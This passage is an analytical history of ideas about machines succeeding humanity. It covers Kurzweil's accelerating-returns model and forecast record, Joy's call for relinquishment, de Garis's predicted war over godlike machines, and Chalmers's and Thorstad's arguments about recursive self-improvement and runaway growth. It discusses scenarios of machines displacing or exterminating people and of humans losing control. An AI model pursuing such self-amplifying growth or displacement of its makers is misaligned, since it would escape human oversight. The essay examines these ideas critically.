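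Parents also know before a child is born that it will feel pain, want company and love at least some of the people around it, because it will have a human nervous system. A machine may have none of these feelings unless its builders manage to give them to it. A laboratory that builds a superior form of life also makes that decision for everyone, whereas a couple who have a child decide mainly for themselves. Minsky saw this problem and asked how many mind-children people should produce, what those mind-children should know and who should choose their attributes, but he did not answer.

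Moravec's plan also fits the comparison with children badly. On Earth he wanted to keep even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", without votes or rights, and he thought this unobjectionable because engineers could build them to enjoy it. No one would accept treating a child that way, even if the parents had arranged for the child to like it. Only the machines in space would be free, and they would owe their human parents nothing. The computer scientist Bill Joy, replying to Moravec in 2000, was alarmed that people might lose a competition with such machines.

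### The robot historian

Manuel De Landa, a Mexican-born writer in New York who earned his living from computer graphics, imagined how robots might forget their human makers, or remember them differently from how humans would like. His *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991) traces the growth of military technology up to bombs and missiles that can find their own targets. It tells part of this history from the viewpoint of a future robot investigating the origins of its own kind. A 1993 article in *Wired* calls this robot "a second narrator of sorts".

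The robot historian would still include people but give them a smaller part, seeing them as "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flowers" that for a time lacked its own reproductive organs. Butler had already compared people to pollinating bees in *Erewhon*, and De Landa applied the comparison to the writing of history. *Some Remarks on the Legacy of Madame Francine Descartes* (Pettman, 2017) quotes, in the course of a satire, passages in which De Landa suggests that a human historian would ask how people put clocks and motors together, while a robot would be more interested in what the machines did to people. It would point out, for instance, that when clockwork was the leading technology, people imagined the world as a system of cogs and wheels.

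In De Landa's account, war acts as a selection process, because competing armies keep the weapons and methods of organisation that win. *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1992), a Voice Literary Supplement review that shares the book's title, explains that great inventors and generals matter much less in his account than the larger processes that work through them. De Landa thought that matter organises itself when conditions are right, as when a spinning bullet becomes stable at a certain speed, and that engineers use such thresholds but do not create them.

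De Landa's comparison of people to insects pollinating machines plays down the choices people make in developing weapons. Governments decide which weapons to pay for and sometimes agree to give one up. A history that leaves out those decisions makes the machines seem to develop by themselves. As a thought about inheritance, his idea is more disturbing than Moravec's forecast, because machines could preserve every document in every archive and still write a history that isn't mainly about humans, in which Napoleon matters less than the bullet.

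De Landa did not present this as good news. In *De Landa Destratified* (1992), a Mondo 2000 interview about the book, he repeated the comparison with pollinating insects but rejected the idea that nature is a ladder on which life stands above rock and consciousness above life. "I don't believe in the progressive logic of human history", he said. On that view, machines might come after people without being better than them, just as people came after bacteria. Moravec's machines, by contrast, stand at the end of a climb from reptile to human and beyond, which makes it easy to see them as worthy heirs.

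## Merging with machines, giving them up, or fighting over them, 1999 to 2010

Unlike De Landa, Ray Kurzweil believed that nature progresses toward greater intelligence. Kurzweil, who had invented a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, described this progress with equations and dates in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and expanded on them in an essay two years later. He expected people to merge with the machines, in which case humanity would have no successor. Some of his early readers wanted to stop the research, one predicted a war over it, and another denied that people could become software.

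### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. The first cells took billions of years to develop, the body plans of animals tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took only a few years. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution and expected it to keep accelerating for the same reason.

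He expressed the law for computing as a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and a and b constants. Then:

V = aW (computers improve in proportion to knowledge)

dW/dt = bV (knowledge grows in proportion to computing power)

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so W = W₀·e^(abt), which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added money. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(gt), more and more machines contribute to knowledge, and the second equation becomes dW/dt = b·e^(gt)·V. The solution is now

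W = W₀·exp[(ab/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

The exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. The formula printed in his essay contains a small error, because its exponent, multiplied out, grows only with the square of time. His assumptions do lead to double exponential growth, though, and his data seemed to fit it. He plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

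Even a double exponential has a finite value on every date, unlike von Foerster's hyperbola. Kurzweil conceded this, writing that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth only appears infinite to people who can't keep up with it. On this account, the singularity depends on the observer, as Vinge had partly granted in 1998.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that computers improve in exact proportion to knowledge. If they improved with the square of knowledge, growth would be hyperbolic and reach infinity in a finite time. If they improved only with its square root, computing power would rise in a straight line. Kurzweil thought his assumption was conservative because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. Hanson had already given a reason to expect the opposite in 1998, when he argued that people make the easiest improvements first.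 The model also assumes that computers produce the new knowledge about computers, but people did almost all of that work without them between 1910 and 1950, so the feedback in the equations did not produce that period's growth.

### What should happen in 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023, and to buy the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. He added that a machine would also need software to think, and that researchers would get it by copying the design of the brain, using microscopic robots in the blood vessels to scan it from inside.

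Ray Kurzweil settled on 2029 as the date for human-level AI. He meant a machine that can pass a demanding version of Turing's test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045. He estimated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, about the capacity of all human brains combined. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times that capacity every year. The calculation doesn't show why a billion should mark the singularity rather than a million or a trillion.

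In an article for general readers, Kurzweil defined the singularity more loosely, as a period in which change is so fast that it irreversibly alters human existence and people combine their brains with computers. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates, and he still stood by them in 2025. But he now describes 2045 mainly as the time by which people will have become a million times more intelligent by linking their brains to computers. This forecast could come true without the one about total computing power, and vice versa.

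### If people become the machines

Butler imagined machines that would rule over people, and Moravec imagined machines that would outlive them. Neither could happen if people became the machines. Kurzweil wrote that "our civilization will remain human", although most of its intelligence would no longer be biological. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes him as promising that people will be funnier, sexier and better at music.

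He said that humanity would continue because individual people would live on with larger minds, and because the new minds would derive from human designs. The second reason would also apply to machines that killed everyone, and it would be strange to say that humanity had survived in that case.

The question of whether individuals would survive merging with machines raises the problems about gradual replacement that Chalmers described, as well as a problem of proportion. Suppose the biological and mechanical parts of a merged mind start out equal, and the mechanical part doubles every year while the biological part stays the same. After twenty years, the biological part is about a millionth of the whole. The person might still feel like the same person, but an outsider would struggle to say how he differed from a machine that had inherited a few human memories.

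Some people would also refuse to merge. Kurzweil thought that superhuman minds would appear to them as "transcendent servants", who would satisfy human wishes with a trivial part of their power out of reverence for their biological ancestors. The merged are therefore a successor to anyone who refuses, much as one half of Bernal's divided species would be to the other. Those who refuse would depend on the goodwill of the merged for their safety, and Vinge could not find a reason for that kind of goodwill when he considered the Meta-Golden Rule.

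Merger also has to happen by the time machines reach the human level. If it comes years later, everyone will have to control or trust separate machines in the meantime, which advocates of merger hope to avoid. Kurzweil expected robots the size of blood cells to be practical by 2030. By late 2025 Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, had put devices with about a thousand electrodes into roughly a dozen patients, mostly so that people with paralysis could control a computer. AI has improved much faster, and without any such link.

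### Testing the curve

Kurzweil's best evidence concerns the price of computing. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described a trillionfold improvement over a century, following a smooth line from the machines that processed the 1890 American census through two world wars and the Great Depression. But he plotted famous machines, which are more likely to have been ahead of their time. The economist William Nordhaus compiled his own figures in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) and also found an improvement of more than a trillionfold, but progress was slow until a sharp break around the Second World War and very fast afterwards. The break suggests that electronics was a special event rather than the product of a continuing law, which a smooth curve would imply.

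Kurzweil's forecast in the essay can be roughly checked against the Nvidia graphics card mentioned earlier, which cost about $2,000 in 2025, or roughly $1,100 in 2001 money, and does about 100 trillion calculations a second. He had forecast 20,000 trillion for $1,000 by about 2023, but he was counting the simpler calculations that neural networks need, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper. With that allowance, the card comes within about a factor of two of his forecast, which is impressive after more than twenty years.

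Computing power has kept growing exponentially, but the doublings have not come faster, as they would in Kurzweil's double exponential. His formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second per $1,000 in 2000. Getting from there to the card takes about fifteen doublings in 25 years, or one every twenty months, whereas in 2001 Kurzweil had reported one a year.

His larger claim was that the rate of all technical progress was doubling every decade. He calculated that the twentieth century had produced about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the twenty-first would produce about 20,000. By the same assumption, the years from 2000 to 2026 should already have brought about 70 years' worth, nearly three times as much as the whole century that introduced aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and computers. There is no unit for measuring such progress, but few people who remember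 both centuries would agree that so much has changed since 2000.

Kurzweil supported the claim with charts of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The charts plot how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line. Critics objected that he had chosen the milestones to fit. In 2005 he answered by plotting fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and the result looked much the same.

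Using other people's lists removes Kurzweil's own bias, but the lists' authors still share the bias of living in the present and knowing recent events in more detail. Suppose a list has milestones 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the points form a straight line that leads to the present. Someone who made a list with the same spacing in 1500 would have got the same line, leading to 1500.

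Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he took thirteen sets of milestones and fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. Logistic growth follows the equation

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M)

where M is a ceiling. While x is small the bracket is close to 1, and the growth looks exponential. It is fastest when x reaches half of M, and then it slows. Modis thought the logistic curve fitted better. It implied that the rate of change in people's lives had already reached its maximum and would decline. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he objected more generally that natural growth always levels off, and that what looks like an endless exponential is the early part of an S-curve.

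Kurzweil had anticipated the objection that exponential growth runs into limits. He agreed that rabbits in a new country multiply until they run out of food, and that every technology follows an S-curve. But he argued that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over, as vacuum tubes replaced relays and transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so growth across the whole sequence can remain exponential. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Chip makers instead stayed with silicon and got much of their improvement from doing many calculations at once. That mistake didn't refute his general point, but a series of past replacements doesn't guarantee that the next one will arrive on time.

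Modis has a similar difficulty, because points from the early part of an S-curve are weak evidence of where its ceiling is. His fit also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, a large claim to base on lists of milestones. If the spacing of the milestones mostly reflects how well people remember the recent past, the lists support neither curve.

### How his forecasts turned out

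Kurzweil dated many of his forecasts, so people can check his judgement more directly. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, took 172 forecasts for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports their ratings and those of a separate group recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 another 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 from the same book, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals.

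| Forecasts for | Raters | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's own count for 2009 was far higher, at 102 correct out of 108 or, in another version, 127 out of 147. Part of the difference comes from how generously one reads the forecasts. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* complained that Kurzweil seemed to count one processor with several cores as several computers. Some statements were also very easy to get right. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. One rater marked the statement about local roads true and the one about intelligent roads false.

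These percentages are better than they look, because someone guessing at random about the details of life twenty years ahead would get almost nothing right. Kurzweil correctly expected that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and that privacy would remain a political issue anyway, which was not obvious in 1999. But in *Accelerating Intelligence*, he expected that by 2009 glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina. For 2019 he forecast that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, and every rater marked this false.

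Most of his misses were predictions that came true later than he said or not at all. If the law were right and he had applied it well, his dates should have been too late about as often as too early. He did better with software than with devices and medicine. Speech recognition and machine translation became common, though several years later than he predicted. *Machines of Loving Grace* recalls his 2009 claim that by 2024 technology could restore him to a biological age of forty. In 2024 he said that from 2029 people who look after themselves would gain at least a year of life expectancy for every year they lived. Many researchers once thought his date for human-level AI was absurdly early, and it no longer looks extreme, but his record gives much less support to the medical half of the merger.

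### Joy's case for giving up the research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that the passage that disturbed him most was one Kurzweil had quoted. The quoted writer argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society was too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This would happen without people choosing to hand over power or machines revolting. Joy then found that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy condemned the crimes but thought that the argument still needed an answer. Butler had made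 a similar argument in 1863, about labour rather than decisions.

Joy was also worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule. He argued that the products of these fields, like robots, could copy themselves, so a single mistake could release a germ or machine that keeps spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large government laboratories, but he expected that small groups would need only knowledge to use the new technologies. He thought defences would not help much, because a shield against self-copying machines would have to be so powerful that it could attack the living world itself. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and he believed that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things.

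Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", meaning limits on the development of the most dangerous technologies and on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the international convention of 1972. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale, and he wanted scientists to swear an ethical oath and report violations.

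The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The 1972 convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy saw that enforcement gets harder as forbidden work comes to look more like legitimate work, and commercial AI research nearly always looks legitimate. So far, though, he has been wrong to expect that advanced AI would need no large facilities. Laboratories train the most capable systems in enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a small group working in secret. This also weakens Vinge's argument that competition makes a ban pointless.

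Kurzweil usually agreed with Joy that the machines were possible. But in *Promise and Peril* (2000), he called these developments inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. He accepted relinquishment in narrow cases, such as machines able to copy themselves in the wild, but thought a broad ban would drive the research underground, where responsible people would have less influence over it. The two therefore disagreed mostly about how much to forbid, though they were further apart on the idea of robots as humanity's heirs. Joy doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be the same person, or even human, and wrote that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

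### De Garis's war

Hugo de Garis, who was building artificial brains at Xiamen University in China, expected that attempts to stop the research would end in mass killing. He coined the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine with godlike intelligence. His 2005 book and his later summary of it, both called *The Artilect War*, divide humanity into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects. Terrans want to prevent this because artilects might exterminate people as pests. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their brains.

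De Garis expects war because the Terrans can win only before artilects exist. They therefore have to strike first, and they would accept the deaths of a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning and will arm themselves in advance. Merging with machines doesn't prevent war either. Terrans see little difference between an artilect and a person who is mostly machine, so seeing more and more Cyborgs makes them strike sooner. Kurzweil had not considered that people who refuse to merge might attack those who do.

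To argue that godlike machines were plausible, de Garis extrapolated from shrinking computer memories to one bit per atom by about 2020. He reasoned that a handheld machine could then work 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain. Nobody had built such a machine by 2020. He also extrapolated the death toll of a war over AI, from about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, through 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, to billions late this century. He fitted this curve to three chosen wars, and no war since 1945 has come close to the death tolls it predicts. Even a sound curve could only show how many people a great war might kill, not that one will happen or that people will fight it over AI.

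De Garis's logic of a first strike is more serious, because frightened states have reasoned the same way about nuclear weapons. But it holds only if each side is sure the other will not compromise, and his own evidence suggests they might. He asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and they usually split about evenly. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. But he also noticed that most of the voters were, like him, torn between awe and horror, and people who can see both sides are less likely to start killing each other over it.

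De Garis openly described Cosmism as a religion for scientists, whose purpose is to serve as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. Cosmists would therefore give up humanity's place willingly, and it matters less to them whether humanity's heirs remember or care about the people who made them.

### Lanier and the people who are not programs

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought Kurzweil and Joy shared a mistake. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its followers hold that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are only such patterns, and that subjective experience is an illusion or doesn't matter. They also believe that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, and that software will improve along with hardware. They infer from these beliefs that computers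 will soon take over the physical world.

Lanier's practical objection was about software. His laptop once took about an hour to index his files. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, indexing took all night. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and many tasks take much more than twice as long when they double in size. Large programs also fill up with old code that nobody dares to change. He therefore doubted that faster chips would produce cleverer machines without new ideas, and he predicted "a planet of helpdesks", where nearly everyone would work at keeping the computers running.

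Lanier gave the example of someone who builds a neural network and waits for faster hardware to make it intelligent. He replied that systems which change fast can't change very much. Germs, for example, quickly develop resistance to drugs but do not quickly turn into owls. This objection has held up poorly, because researchers have since made neural networks enormously larger, and the networks gained new abilities in language and programming. This progress also required new ideas, as Lanier said, but far fewer than he expected.

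Lanier's objection to Turing's test has aged better. If a judge can't tell a machine from a person, the machine may have become more intelligent, or the judge may have lowered his standards. Lanier thought that people already lowered theirs when they borrowed money they didn't need in order to please the simple programs that calculated their credit ratings. He also doubted that people could recognise a superior being, and advised anybody confident that they could to visit a dog show, where owners see all sorts of things in their pets. Both points matter for inheritance, because people who were impressed enough by a machine could mistake it for humanity's heir.

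Lanier drew what he called a circle of empathy around the beings that deserve moral consideration, and he left computers outside it. He admitted that this was partly a matter of faith, but he thought his opponents had no proof either. He also thought that treating machines as people was already doing harm by encouraging engineers to write bad software and users to put up with it. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument*, which Edge published, and agreed that subjective experience is real and important. This makes Kurzweil's own position harder to defend, because a merged civilisation might be like George Eliot's machines, which debate without being conscious.

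### Religion and inevitability

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis had taken over the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. In the modern version, evolution takes the place of God, the corruption lies in the human body, and a computer provides the purified one. Geraci added that such promises bring robotics money and prestige. Kurzweil's promises did attract paying customers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that the Singularity University, which he helped to found, charged executives $15,000 for nine days.

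The forecasts' resemblance to religion doesn't show that they are false. People told stories about flying and about miracles that healed the blind long before there were aeroplanes or eye operations. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion only if forecasters may be relying on hope instead of evidence. That suspicion is reasonable in Kurzweil's case, because he was born in 1948 and his dates leave him a chance of living forever. But it does not seem to hold for forecasters in general. In 2012 Armstrong and his colleague Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts of human-level AI and found no tendency for people to place it just within their own lifetimes. Geraci's reading helps to explain why people find Kurzweil's conclusion attractive, but the price of computing has to be checked separately.

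Kurzweil's claim that all this is inevitable is more open to criticism. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace similar claims to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal mining. Adams later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that Kurzweil went further than a forecaster can when he extended his law back to the Big Bang and called the singularity humanity's "destiny". Even a long trend can support only a claim about what is likely, not a claim that the universe has a purpose.

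Fisher and Severini also point out that a belief in inevitability can reinforce itself. If a laboratory is convinced that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, it has a reason to try to be first, which gives its rivals more reason to hurry. The resulting race then looks like proof that nobody could have stopped it. Vinge cited the same competition as a reason the singularity would happen, but he treated this competition as a given, although it depends partly on what people believe.

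The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less certain. In 2009 he wrote that a posthuman future would come only if present trends in technology continued and superintelligence was possible to build. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

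## Testing the argument for runaway growth, 2008 to 2026

Kurzweil based his argument on trend curves, while Good's 1965 argument relied on machines designing better machines. For more than forty years, hardly any academic philosopher examined Good's argument. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers suspected that its speculative flavour had put them off. He rewrote it as a set of premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument fails. Economists meanwhile searched growth statistics for signs of a runaway process. In September 2026, nine of them estimated how strongly AI already speeds up its own development.

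### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, and he qualified each of them with the words "absent defeaters":

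1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers commits himself on dates much less than Vinge or Kurzweil does. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their existing ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be true by definition if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

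Chalmers gave two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

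The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Having children is a way of creating human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve the method enough to yield geniuses. Brain emulation has the same drawback, because copying an ordinary brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers expected programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be "extendible", meaning that people could easily improve these methods to produce more intelligent systems.

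Walsh thought this step confused being good at a task with being good at improving how one learns it. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people had slowly improved deep learning without any help from speech recognisers. People also find it far easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning. The objection was fair in 2016, but it applies only to systems that do work unrelated to AI research. Language models now write software and run experiments, which is much of what AI researchers do, so getting better at this work can also mean getting better at improving learning algorithms.

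Chalmers used mathematical induction to argue for the step from AI+ to superintelligence. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer. It can then design a machine at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and each later machine can do the same. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the 49th machine in the series reaches that level.

This argument works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He saw that it might fail, because each gain might lead to a smaller one. But he found it plausible because Turing was able to design a computer, which the average person doesn't do, even though the difference between them is relatively small.

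In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the most thorough philosophical reply to Chalmers, Thorstad (2024) criticizes this example on two grounds. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer. Thorstad is right that the example can't establish the thesis. But Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and only for some type of machine that people can build.

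He also showed that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence. It needs only one ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The link may be weak. Runaway progress in programming would probably spread to science, but there is less reason to think it would spread to wisdom or peacemaking.

Chalmers thought that if the argument failed, the most likely reason would be that people, or the machines themselves, decided not to continue. He once discussed a possible ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to develop the technology first.

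### One equation with three outcomes

A single equation is enough to show what the disagreement about proportionality amounts to:

dI/dt = I^β

Here I is intelligence, t is time and β (beta) measures how much a gain in intelligence helps with the next gain. If I starts at 1, the doublings take these times:

| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
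| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 62 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−β) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, growth is exponential. With β = 2, it is hyperbolic, as in von Foerster's population model, and all the doublings together take no more than 1 unit of time. With β = 0.5, the solution is I = (1 + t/2)², so growth continues, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

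In 1998 Hanson disputed a calculation by Yudkowsky in which speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. In this calculation β is 2 because a machine that runs twice as fast does twice as much work in a calendar year, and each piece of work adds a fixed percentage to a speed that is already twice as high. An earlier version is in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring at the Singularity", which Chalmers quotes. At the time, he expected the singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay "obsolete" and gave up both the date and the argument from hardware trends.

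Chalmers called this a speed explosion and distinguished it from an intelligence explosion, much as Vinge had separated faster minds from better ones. If the two happened together, and each generation took two years of subjective work and was twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the last, there would in theory be infinitely many generations within four calendar years. Physical limits would end the series at some point, but Chalmers saw no reason to expect those limits to be near the human level.

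Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in effect splits β into two parts. As Thorstad explains, Bostrom divided the design effort put into improving a machine by the machine's "recalcitrance", the effort each further gain requires. If design effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence, β is 1 when recalcitrance stays constant, 2 when recalcitrance halves with each doubling of intelligence, and 0.5 when recalcitrance grows with the square root of intelligence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

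The central dispute is about which value of β describes research. The evidence has to come from how research and economies have behaved, because nobody can work out the value by reflecting on what intelligence is.

### Growth in the long run

Robin Hanson, who had pressed Vinge on the speed of the singularity in 1998, wrote an essay that year on what could make growth explosive, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998). He argued that human impatience limits today's growth, since people invest only if the return makes up for the wait. If some technology paid well enough, people would invest all they had, and only the world's total wealth would limit growth. Based on estimates of growth since 10,000 BC, he expected this change around 2150.

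In "Economics of the Singularity" (2008), Hanson described human history as a series of growth modes. Growth was roughly exponential within each mode, and the transitions between modes were comparatively abrupt.

| Mode | Approximate doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 15 years |

Farming made growth nearly 280 times faster, and industry made it 60 times faster again. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought machines able to do almost any human job could cause such a jump, because factories can build machines much faster than families can raise workers.

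The table shows that very large accelerations have happened, and that people who extrapolated the growth of their own time would not have predicted them. But it contains only two jumps, which are too few to predict when a third will happen or whether there will be one, and the figures for hunters are little better than guesses about population.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for warning signs in modern statistics. He argued that the key question is how easily information, meaning computing and what it produces, can replace other inputs such as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses switch to information so readily as it gets cheaper that its share of their spending grows. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks, and growth depends increasingly on whatever remains scarce.

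*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the labour force stays constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. The ratio of capital's income to labour's then rises in proportion to the 0.2 power of effective capital per worker. If capital starts with a third of all income, a tenfold increase in effective capital raises its share to 44 percent, and a thousandfold increase raises it to 67 percent. Economic growth speeds up although innovation doesn't, because capital, which improves by 10 percent a year, makes up a growing share of the economy. Wages grow four-fifths as fast as output, so the workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

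Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with the data. One was that productivity growth should be accelerating, but it was slowing down. Another was that capital owners' share of income should be climbing towards 100 percent. In the United States, their share has risen since 2000 but is still less than half. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, the best estimates contradicted four of the six predictions. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary of the paper, reports his conclusion that there will be no singularity before 2100.

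These tests are good evidence that computers had not already put the economy on a runaway path, but weaker evidence about what comes next. The final version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021), appeared before language models were in wide use, and the tests are designed to detect a gradual approach to runaway growth. If Hanson is right that growth modes change abruptly, the same tests applied to Britain in 1700 would have found no sign of the coming industrial revolution.

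### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad began by arguing that supporters of the singularity need very strong evidence. They expect machines to improve at an exponential or even faster rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, and hardly anything grows like that for long. It isn't enough to point out that nobody has ruled it out. This is a fair demand of anyone who predicts such extreme growth. But the worry that people will lose control of AI can rest on a much weaker claim, since a few doublings beyond the human level might be enough for that to happen.

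His best evidence concerns research productivity. He compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, although their research became eighteen times less productive.

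Thorstad anticipated the objection that machines would be better researchers. He replied that good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking, so machines would face the same difficulty. That is right, but the number of researchers also matters. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years for four decades, despite the eighteenfold decline in research productivity, because they kept adding researchers and money. The number of human researchers can't grow at that rate forever. If machines do the research, however, every improvement in AI also increases research capacity.

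The equation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that a research staff of fixed size produces progress with β = 0.5, so that ideas get harder to find and growth slows. Now let machines replace the staff, and let their total research effort R grow in proportion to I:

dI/dt = R × I^0.5 = I × I^0.5 = I^1.5

Ideas are as hard to find as before, but β has risen from 0.5 to 1.5 and growth runs away. If the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so that progress rises only with the square root of their number, β is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. The calculation assumes that machines can do all of the research; any part that people still have to do slows the rest.

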